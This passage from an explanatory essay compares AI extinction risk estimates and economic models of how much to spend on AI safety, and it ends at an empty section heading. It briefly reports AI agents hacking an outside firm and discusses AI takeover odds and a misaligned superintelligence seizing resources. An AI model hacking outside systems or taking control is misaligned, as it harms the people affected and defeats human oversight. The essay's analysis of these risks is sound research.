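The next year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another group was asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome.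 Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

Newer estimates from people who work on the problem are much higher. In February 2026, 59 people at a private meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent said most of their estimate came from the effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed.

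Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of more than 10% covers only the death of all humans within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic, and later said the risk from existing models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
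|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% |

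The periods make a big difference. If the danger were the same every year, a probability *p* over *n* years would correspond to this probability over ten years:

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(10/n)

If the risk is spread evenly over time, the safety leaders' 25% before 2100 is about 4% a decade, and the tournament experts' 3% is about 0.4%. Hubinger's 10% is more than twice the safety leaders' figure per decade, although it looks lower. A steady 10% a decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, but hardly anyone expects the risk to be steady. If it is greatest when the first superintelligent systems appear and then passes, someone could reasonably estimate 10% for the next decade and 12% for the whole period to 2100.

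The choice of outcome can matter just as much. In the discussion after the safety leaders' survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction, so a headline could accurately report his views as either 35% or 9%.

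The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It repeats some questions, which can show whether the same people change their minds. In 2026, for example, it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, as the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from the institute, covers both sides of the priorities dispute. Its questions are about democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies and about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then directly from AI. Separating AI from other causes avoids the ambiguity in the safety leaders' survey.

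Even forecasting specialists can make errors because of how a question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on its LEAP panel. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the error came from a question that asked for a prediction of other people's judgments. Expecting 30% of a panel to say that AI progress was rapid is different from thinking there is a 30% chance that it will be rapid.

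### Do only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction?

In April 2026 *Nature* reported that few AI scientists rank extinction as their greatest worry. The original research is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the researchers sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories.

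Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Power concentration, at 3.9%, was barely more common than existential risk, so the survey gives little support for putting control asymmetry first.

The figures are low partly because the researchers divided the answers into narrow categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately from existential risk. Adding them to it gives at most 8.4%, since some answers may have fallen into more than one category. Adding inequality, profit-driven development and criticism of technology companies to power concentration gives at most 13%. Grouped this way, both fears would be among the most common in the survey.

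A person's greatest worry also doesn't show how likely they think a risk is. Someone could think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about fraud, because fraud is happening now, so the 3.4% is compatible with the 5% median from 2023. The 3.4% is also dated, since the researchers collected the answers in June and July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents hacked an outside firm.

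Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not inevitable.

### Can anyone check the numbers?

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from how often houses burn down. There is no such frequency, or base rate, for AI catastrophes. Waiting won't help much either. Suppose one person gives extinction a 1% chance in the next decade and another gives it 10%. If it happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it doesn't, the result will barely favor the first person, because survival was only 1.1 times as likely on their forecast (99%) as on the other (90%).

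Forecasters' accuracy can at least be checked on questions that resolve sooner. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions settled by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives examples from three tests on which language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected.

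The group with the lowest estimate of extinction also underestimated AI progress the most. This is a reason to give its 0.38% estimate less weight, to the extent that the estimate depended on AI improving slowly. It doesn't show that a higher number is right, because a forecaster who was wrong about how well a model would do at mathematics could still be right that capable models won't try to take over.

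The choice of respondents can also bias the results. The AI safety leaders were at a meeting about existential risk, and most people who think the risk is tiny don't go to such meetings. One critic estimated that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. The critic also complained that they had been encouraged to read essays arguing for particular priorities, and that their answers were then presented as the views of the field's leaders. The organizer replied that attendees had decided by vote which essays became prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

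That criticism matters for the survey's most surprising result. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, the most extreme form of control asymmetry. On average, respondents leaned very slightly toward putting less effort into misaligned AI, although those who expected powerful AI by 2032 leaned the other way. The result is surprising because these respondents take extinction very seriously. But the question was about where additional effort should go, so they may have considered AI-enabled power seizures neglected rather than more likely.

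Selection can also affect surveys of ordinary AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey, to which about 20,000 researchers were invited. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions took the perspective of people who fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that somebody will build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of that, and a 10% chance of disaster if it happens, would have to answer 10% even though they put the risk at 4%. Selection could also lower the estimates, because people who think AI research might kill everyone have a good reason not to become AI researchers.

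### The case against p(doom)

Some critics think numbers like Hubinger's are worthless. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the objection that people who quote a p(doom) are only giving their gut feeling. GZERO Media objects that the underlying argument is vague. When someone asked Jacob Coxon how AI would end humanity, he suggested a new virus or attacks on critical infrastructure, which GZERO Media classes as crises that could kill people without ending civilization. It adds that talk of all-powerful AI helps companies preparing to go public.

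The commercial argument doesn't fit Hubinger well, because he said that his employer had no plan for keeping superintelligence aligned and was not clearly on track to find one, which is unlikely to attract investors. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. "More than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and GZERO Media itself restated it as "around a 10% chance".

Breakthrough Journal argues that extinction is the wrong standard. It points out that RAND's researchers ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. A p(doom) that counts only extinction would leave out that war. This is a good reason to ask about several levels of harm, as the Delphi researchers did, but the probability of the worst level is still meaningful.

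A person's p(doom) is much better evidence of their views than of the actual risk, especially when they don't specify an outcome or a date. Someone who says 30% will probably accept much more burdensome precautions than someone who says 0.1%, and would change their mind for different reasons.

Richards and colleagues also argue that forecasts of AI's near future are useful, but that the unknowns multiply so quickly further ahead that planning around distant forecasts is impractical. This counts against estimates for 2100 much more than against the Delphi study, whose five-year period ends in September 2030. It also counts against predictions that control asymmetry will eventually bring down democracy. The argument therefore applies to both sides, and both still have to decide how to act on a probability supported by so little evidence.

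### Why the experts disagree

People may disagree about AI risk because they have different values or because they expect different things to happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) investigated this in *Why They Disagree* by analyzing episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview program, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's arguments about AI into five types of premises: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other guests and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted.

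The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. The researchers focused on "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. Claims about causes made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Differences over values accounted for 11% of the root disagreements.

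The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about the risk from AI. LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He expects AI to improve gradually, with defensive AI systems protecting people from harmful ones. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. He replies to LeCun that permanent safety would require enormously complex software to stay free of errors indefinitely, and that people would get no second chance after an existential failure.

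The pattern was similar for jobs, where 48% of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Arguments about AI companions depended more on values and definitions, such as whether a relationship with a machine counts as real, but there were too few of these arguments for the difference to be statistically clear.

If disagreements about extinction are mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence could in principle narrow them, but this may be slow. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months working through their differences and still barely moved closer to agreement.

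The sample included only guests of one podcast, which tends toward scientific and technological argument. A different program might have brought out more conflict over values. The language models also had to infer premises that speakers left unstated, including 42.5% of the premises about values. Two people checked the results for 30 of the speakers.

The study also compared optimists and pessimists about the same risk, whereas the dispute over priorities is between people who would put different risks first. Two people could agree that there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI and that police will certainly make more wrongful arrests like Reid's, but still disagree about which problem should get the next million dollars. Better forecasts would not settle that disagreement, because one person might count expected deaths while the other might argue from people's rights, as Loi and colleagues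 do.

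## Ranking the risks by expected loss

Economists compare harms as different as car crashes and air pollution by putting a price on each. Doing the same for AI requires a price for a death. US government agencies use about $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. The figure reflects what people will give up for small reductions in their risk of dying, so it doesn't imply that anyone would accept certain death for $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

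### A worked example

About 340 million people live in the United States. At $10 million each, losing all of them would cost $3.4 quadrillion, which is about 110 times the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years, a figure that has expert estimates on both sides of it. The expected loss is:

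1% × $3.4 quadrillion = $34 trillion

Suppose control asymmetry is certain to cost the country 1% of GDP every year, through higher prices, lost wages and bad decisions that nobody can correct. One percent of GDP is a little over $310 billion (Gilson, 2026). Over ten years that comes to about $3.1 trillion, so the expected loss from the extinction risk is eleven times as large.

The break-even probability is the chance of extinction at which the two losses would be equal:

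p* = $3.1 trillion / $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.09%

The break-even point is about 1 in 1,100, or 0.09%. Anyone who ranks by expected loss and thinks extinction this decade is more likely than that must put it first, even if they think it very unlikely. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether the risk is that high. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the experts' median of about 0.4% a decade is above the break-even point, while the superforecasters' median of about 0.05% is below it. The break-even point rises with the size of the certain harm. If control asymmetry cost 5% of GDP a year, the break-even point would be about 0.46%.

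The example counts only people who are alive now, and Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that governments should do the same. The paper puts the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash, and concludes that this is enough to justify much more spending on prevention. If governments also counted everyone who might live in the future, the paper says, they would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would never accept.

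### Where the next dollar should go

Choosing between programs requires comparing the loss each would avert per dollar, not just the size of the problem it addresses. Suppose a government has $10 billion to spend. Spending it on AI safety research that lowers the 1% risk to 0.999% would avert $34 billion of expected loss, or $3.40 per dollar. Spending it on audits, appeals and competition enforcement that reduce the certain harm by 2% would avert about $62 billion, or about $6.20 per dollar. The second program is the better buy, even though the first addresses a problem eleven times as large.

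This result would reverse if the research lowered the risk by two thousandths instead of one, because it would then avert $68 billion. Nobody can measure the effect of a research program that precisely.

The answer can also change as the government spends the money, because the cheapest improvements usually come first. If a second $10 billion of audits and appeals averted only $31 billion, the government should then switch to safety research. A sensible budget could therefore include both, even for someone who is sure which problem is worse.

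Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about the diminishing returns to information security spending, a company should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it, and often much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to the money organizations spend on supervising AI agents. If it also held for extinction, it would cap spending on a $34 trillion expected loss at about $12.6 trillion. The cap doesn't show that any spending is worthwhile, since the right amount would be zero if nothing reduced the risk.

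### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. His starting point is Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. In his model, people spend a share *s* of their income on reducing a one-time risk of extinction and consume the rest. The best share satisfies:

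s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

The first term, *η*, is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second, *δ*, is the risk itself. The third, *V*, is the value of a person's remaining life, counted in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is worth about 180 years. For a rough estimate, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

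0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

His full model needs an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the danger arrives after ten years and the risk starts at 1%. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

With these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. This is far higher than 1.8% mainly because effectiveness in the baseline is 0.275, more than 27 times the rough guess. The value of life falls to about 102 years of consumption because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives, the model discounts the future, and heavy spending makes each remaining dollar of consumption more valuable. The condition still holds, since 0.275 × 0.67% × 102 is about 0.188, and a spending share of 15.8%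 gives the same number on the left side.

Jones treats these inputs as uncertain. He ran 10 million simulations with the starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, the removable share anywhere from none to all, and wide ranges for the other main inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. When he raised the upper limit on the starting risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

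In 33.1% of the original runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the first dollar spent on safety is worth less than a dollar of consumption, because the risk is small, money does little to reduce it, or both. A baseline risk of 0.1% is low enough to produce this result. That is slightly above the 0.09% break-even point in the worked example, so a danger can have a larger expected loss than a certain harm and still not justify any spending.

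### Would the baseline spending pay for itself?

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. At the present size of the US economy, spending that share for ten years would cost about $49 trillion. It would lower the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $11 trillion at the prices in the worked example. The cost even exceeds the $34 trillion expected loss from the whole risk.

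The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but compares it with ten years of sacrifice as though they were one. If all ten years count, the first dollar of spending averts only about 40 cents of expected loss, and the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. If the risk were 3% instead of 1%, though, the first dollar would avert slightly more than a dollar of expected loss.

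The rough estimate still holds, but at a lower figure. In the conference slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari restates it as about $1,000 per person, compared with about $14,000 in the baseline. Since the $10 million covers a person's whole remaining life, the $1,000 should be a total for the decade. For 340 million people, that is $34 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP. Jones's percentages are therefore a poor guide to a budget, but his condition correctly identifies what a government would need to know.

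### Whether to build the technology at all

Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much risk would be acceptable in return for the wealth it could bring. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose between two futures. In one, people keep control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the important decisions. If its goals match people's, consumption grows by 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies immediately. The planner is indifferent when:

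W₀ = (1 − p) × W_A, so p* = 1 − W₀ / W_A

*W₀* is total welfare in the slow-growing future, *W_A* is total welfare in the rich one, and *p* is the chance of extinction. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the highest acceptable chance of extinction in the baseline is 0.28%, so the planner would reject a technology with the 1% risk that Jones starts from.

That threshold depends heavily on risk aversion (*θ*), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. This table varies *θ* and keeps the other baseline assumptions the same.

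| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

When *θ* is above 1, the welfare a person can get from a year of life has a limit, however rich they are. People who already live fairly well are close to that limit, so enormous wealth would add little to their welfare, while extinction would take all of it away. When *θ* is 1, there is no limit, and enough wealth can justify almost any risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1 because most studies of individuals' choices support it, but they warn that nobody knows whether an estimate from such choices applies to how humanity should treat its own survival.

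Their planner also discounts the future by 3% a year, so in the baseline it would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided the extinction was at least 196 years away. At that discount rate, welfare that far off counts about 0.28% as much as the same welfare today, so this judgment is nearly the same as the one about immediate extinction.

The paper's most dramatic result is that, with *θ* at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even if the chance of immediate extinction were 1%, with a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10%. These sacrifices come out of an economy that AI has made extremely rich. When consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up seven-eighths of it means reaching each level of consumption about seven years later, though the people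 alive at the start would still have to live on an eighth of what they could have had.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. But their figures are the most the planner would pay for complete success, so they don't establish how much to spend on safety work that may fail.

### Can money buy safety?

Neither paper measures what safety spending achieves. Growiec and Prettner don't need an estimate for their calculations, and Jones assumes one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger, and illustrates why this matters with a company that must keep the chance of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month and finish developing its most powerful model within 30 months. Without new safety research, that model would carry about 57 times the permitted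 risk, so the research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company uses all its computing power for safety and each halving takes 2.9 months, it needs about 17 months. If research is half as productive, the company needs more than 34 months and can't meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), measures the cost of safety research in computing power taken from a company's customers. Where the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, moving computing power to safety research early lowers it to 14%, and customers lose services worth about two months of what they would normally receive. In Jones's baseline, spending an entire year of US GDP lowers the chance of extinction by only a quarter of a percentage point. The two scenarios start from different levels of risk, but that doesn't come close to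 explaining the gap. Gan describes the results as a scenario built on judgments about risk, and Jones likewise chose his effectiveness figure without data. Whether safety research is worth far more than it costs or not worth funding depends on which assumption about its effectiveness is closer to the truth.

It is also unclear who could use so much money. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. Dividing 1% of US GDP among them would give each about $775 million a year. More people work on alignment now, but training researchers takes years. The money could buy computing power for safety experiments much sooner, though someone would still have to design them.

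Safety research is also hard to separate from the rest of AI. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. After a conference where Jones presented his paper, Gans wrote in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the danger from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. If that is right, most of the loss would come from delays to medicines, products and income, which a research budget leaves out. Gans thinks AI is too valuable for anyone to accept such a slowdown.

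Gans also doubts the risk itself, arguing that people won't threaten a superintelligence that makes them rich, so it would have no need to kill them in self-defense. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the related criticism that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would do harm and doesn't examine its incentives. Gans's argument is weaker against the system with unlimited goals that Bales describes, which might take the resources people need even if they posed no threat to it. Still, a modeler who sets the risk at 1% has made an assumption about whether a superintelligence would have reason to harm people.

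### What people actually pay to prevent extinction

Governments already spend a little money on one extinction risk, asteroid strikes. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) calculates what American spending on asteroid defense implies about the value of a life. Large asteroids have about a 2.4-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the United States or a substantial part of it. Chevalier guesses that NASA's program halved the risk, which over ten years lowers the chance of disaster by 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that is about 4,080 expected deaths averted. The program cost at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, because people have fewer years left by the time the danger arrives.

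Using $0.75 million in the worked example reverses its ranking. Extinction would then cost $255 trillion, so a 1% chance of it would be an expected loss of about $2.6 trillion, less than the certain harm of $3.1 trillion. The break-even probability would rise to about 1.2%.

Spending may be low because people care less about the end of humanity than about the same number of separate deaths, although many would say the opposite, since extinction also ends every family, language and project. People may also find tiny probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defense by NASA, so hostility doesn't seem to be the cause. Countries also have a reason to let others pay. A country that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but one that deflects an asteroid or makes AI safe protects everybody. Chevalier points out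 that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, and worries that if rich countries restrained AI, others might develop it faster to collect the profits.

Asteroid defense budgets show what governments chose to spend, which may be too little. Most governments also neglected pandemic preparation before Covid-19, and few people now think that neglect showed pandemic deaths were unimportant.

### Putting a price on control asymmetry

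The 1% of GDP in the worked example is made up. No equivalent of Jones's model seems to exist for control asymmetry as a whole, and the nearest estimates cover only parts of it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) looks at companies that sell access to their AI to other software makers while competing with them for customers. Such a company can give its rivals slower or less capable service, which gains it some of their customers but loses it fees if the rivals leave. Besanson estimates the resulting losses at $35 billion to $95 billion a year, counting users worldwide.

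ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, and if each loses about $18 a year, the total loss is about $16 billion. Besanson chose the $18 by judgment, using comparable digital services as a guide, and offers the totals only as orders of magnitude. The totals cover one kind of unfair competition and leave out wrongful arrests, secret scores and political influence.

Even perfect economic data would not show some of the missing harm. If the screening program rejects the bookkeeper and the employer hires somebody equally good, she loses a wage and the other applicant gains one. GDP stays the same, so a calculation based on it would record no harm. Such a calculation could even record some harms as benefits. GDP would rise, for example, if the three largest AI companies collected a critical mass of data and sold it to a government that used it for surveillance, as one expert on the panel run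 by Saeri and colleagues imagined.

Lost rights are even harder to price. Economists could ask people what they would pay to avoid a week in jail like Randal Quran Reid's, but a rich person would offer more than a poor one, even though the injustice would be the same. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns that concentrated power could disrupt democratic processes and affect people's moral and political lives in qualitative ways. Self-government has no market price, partly because no one can sell their share of it. And if Loi and colleagues are right that people are entitled to a fair decision, compensating them for an unfair one doesn't satisfy that entitlement.

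Leaving these harms out of the calculation values them at zero, which can distort the ranking badly. Lashkari asks about existential catastrophes that don't end in death, including the concentration of economic and political power. Suppose permanent tyranny would take away a tenth of the value of every American's life. That loss would be $340 trillion, and a 1% chance of it would be an expected loss of $3.4 trillion, more than the entire certain harm in the example. Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right fraction. But anyone who values control asymmetry only by its present effect on GDP leaves out its worst outcome, even though they value loss of control entirely by its worst outcome.

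Totals and averages also don't show who suffers. If two people consume $50,000 each, their total is the same as when one consumes $95,000 and the other $5,000. Growiec and Prettner show how a formula can give extra weight to equality, even to the point where only the worst-off person counts, but they leave this weight out of their main calculations. They acknowledge that large parts of the population could do badly even under AI that aimed to serve human welfare. Adding up the harm from extinction hides little about who bears it, because everyone does. But control asymmetry by definition harms some people and benefits others, so a total leaves out what most of its critics object to.

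### What the economists reply

Economists can answer that governments have to choose even if they refuse to name a price. A government that pays for ten more labor inspectors and no safety researchers has already decided that the inspectors are worth more. Chevalier's asteroid calculation shows that such decisions imply a price even when nobody writes it down, and a written price is easier to challenge. Economists can also adjust prices to count a dollar lost by a poor person more heavily than one lost by a rich person. These are good answers to the complaint about averages, but they don't persuade people who think some rights should not be traded at all.

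Lashkari praises Jones for taking up an important problem despite the missing data, and for making his assumptions visible. Jones told Gilson that he can't say what the right number is, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley argue that risk estimates don't have to be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value.

That last reply works well for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but setting a budget also requires some idea of what the money would achieve. At $10 million a life, $10 billion of safety research pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by about three in a million. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of only about one in a million for that sum, while Gan's more hopeful scenario implies one many times larger than needed. The case for spending far more than governments do now is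 therefore plausible, but it rests on a belief about how well safety research works, and placing a high value on life doesn't provide the missing evidence for that belief.

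## How much weak evidence should count

Governments often have to act on speculative risks, such as an AI catastrophe, before anyone has good evidence for them. How far they should act on weak evidence depends on how they choose between uncertain options and on what they propose to do.

### Known odds and guessed odds

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked his readers to imagine two urns. The first contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second also contains 100 red and black balls, but in an unknown proportion. You name a color, draw a ball, and win $100 if it matches. Many people would rather draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences, because if the chance of red is below 50%, the chance of black must be above 50%.

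Ambiguity aversion, the economists' term for a dislike of unknown odds, doesn't settle which AI risk should come first, because it can favor either one. Someone who dislikes not knowing the chance of losing control of AI may pay extra to reduce that chance. But the effect of safety research is also unknown, so the same dislike may lead someone to fund audits of screening programs instead, because their results are easier to predict.

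Refusing to use rough numbers doesn't remove the need to judge weak evidence. Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal 1986 launch without evidence from large trials. People who manage risks routinely rely on experts' imprecise and disputed judgments, and they have to when doing nothing is also a choice.

### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a precaution costs $3.1 trillion over ten years and would halve the risk of losing $3.4 quadrillion, the value of all American lives at $10 million each. It pays for itself if:

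½ × p × $3.4 quadrillion > $3.1 trillion, so p > 0.18%

Suppose also that estimates of the risk range from 0.01% to 5%, which is narrower than the real spread among experts. The table gives the expected loss at each end, including the cost of the precaution.

| | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | $0.34 trillion | $170 trillion |
| **Take the precaution** | $3.27 trillion | $88.1 trillion |

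One approach is to average the estimates and compare expected losses. Giving the two ends equal weight produces a risk of about 2.5%, nearly 14 times the break-even point, so the government should take the precaution. It should do so even if it gives the 5% estimate only 4% of the weight. However, forecasters often combine opinions with a geometric average, which stops one high answer from dominating. Here it gives 0.22%, only just above the break-even point. The ordinary average makes more sense for someone who thinks either estimate might be the true probability.

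Worst-case choice means acting on the most alarming estimate of the probability of extinction. If that estimate is 5%, the precaution cuts the expected loss from $170 trillion to $88.1 trillion, so the government should take it. The weakness of this rule is that one very worried expert can decide the result. The rule also has to use the worst probability rather than the worst outcome, because the worst outcome is extinction with or without the precaution, and a government that looked only at outcomes would never pay to make extinction less likely.

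Minimax regret means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. If the government takes the precaution and the risk is really 0.01%, it ends up $2.93 trillion worse off than if it had done nothing. If it does nothing and the risk is really 5%, it ends up $81.9 trillion worse off than if it had taken the precaution. Under this rule, it should take the precaution.

The three rules agree because 5% is far above the break-even point. If the estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.3%, the average would be about 0.16%, and averaging and minimax regret would both favor doing nothing. Worst-case choice would still favor the precaution.

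Better information about the precaution could matter more than better information about the risk. If the precaution removed 1% of the risk instead of half, the break-even point would rise to about 9%, and all three rules would reject the precaution. Learning that the risk was between 1% and 5% would not change any of their verdicts.

A study that revealed the true risk would be worth about $1.5 trillion to a government that gave the two ends equal weight, because it would have a 50% chance of preventing a $2.93 trillion mistake. But if the danger is spread evenly over the decade, waiting a year for the result would cost about $4 trillion in lost protection. The government would do better to start the precaution and the study together, as long as it could cancel the precaution later.

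### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Multiplying probability by consequence can give strange results when the probability is tiny. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will come back tomorrow and use magic to reward him. Suppose the reward is 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion. The expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the offer.

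In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any ordinary benefit, even a guaranteed one. Most people instinctively reject it, but Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting it leads to conclusions that are harder to accept.

In an example from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, you have a ticket that guarantees you one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which multiplies the years by ten again and lowers the probability by another tenth of a percent. After 50,000 such trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living beyond today. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond, none of them comfortable. You can accept the whole series, which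 is fanatical. You can refuse some trade however large the gain, which they call timid. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before and yet the last is not better than the first. Growiec and Prettner's baseline model is timid in this sense, because it limits how much welfare wealth can bring.

This puzzle is no reason to ignore a 1% chance of extinction. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that, and Price points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

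But the effect of a single grant may well be tiny. In Jones's baseline, $10 billion of safety research lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million. A $1 million grant would then lower it by about one in 10 billion. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $340,000, less than the grant costs. If the grant's supporters also count a quadrillion people who might live in the future, it saves 100,000 expected lives at $10 each. That does resemble the mugger's offer, since nearly all the value comes from multiplying an enormous number by a probability that nobody could measure.

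Supporters can reply that most individual contributions to a large project have tiny effects, just as one vote hardly ever decides an election, and that a government should judge a research program as a whole. This works if the whole program has a substantial effect, but in Jones's baseline even $10 billion has a very small one. A road safety rule that lowered every American's risk of death by one in a million would almost certainly save about 340 people, while research that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would almost certainly save nobody, even though the expected number of lives saved is the same. Anyone who ignores probabilities below some cut-off would fund the rule and refuse the research. They would also have to explain whether the cut-off applies to one grant, one country's program or the whole world's, because dividing up the spending differently could change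 their decision.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

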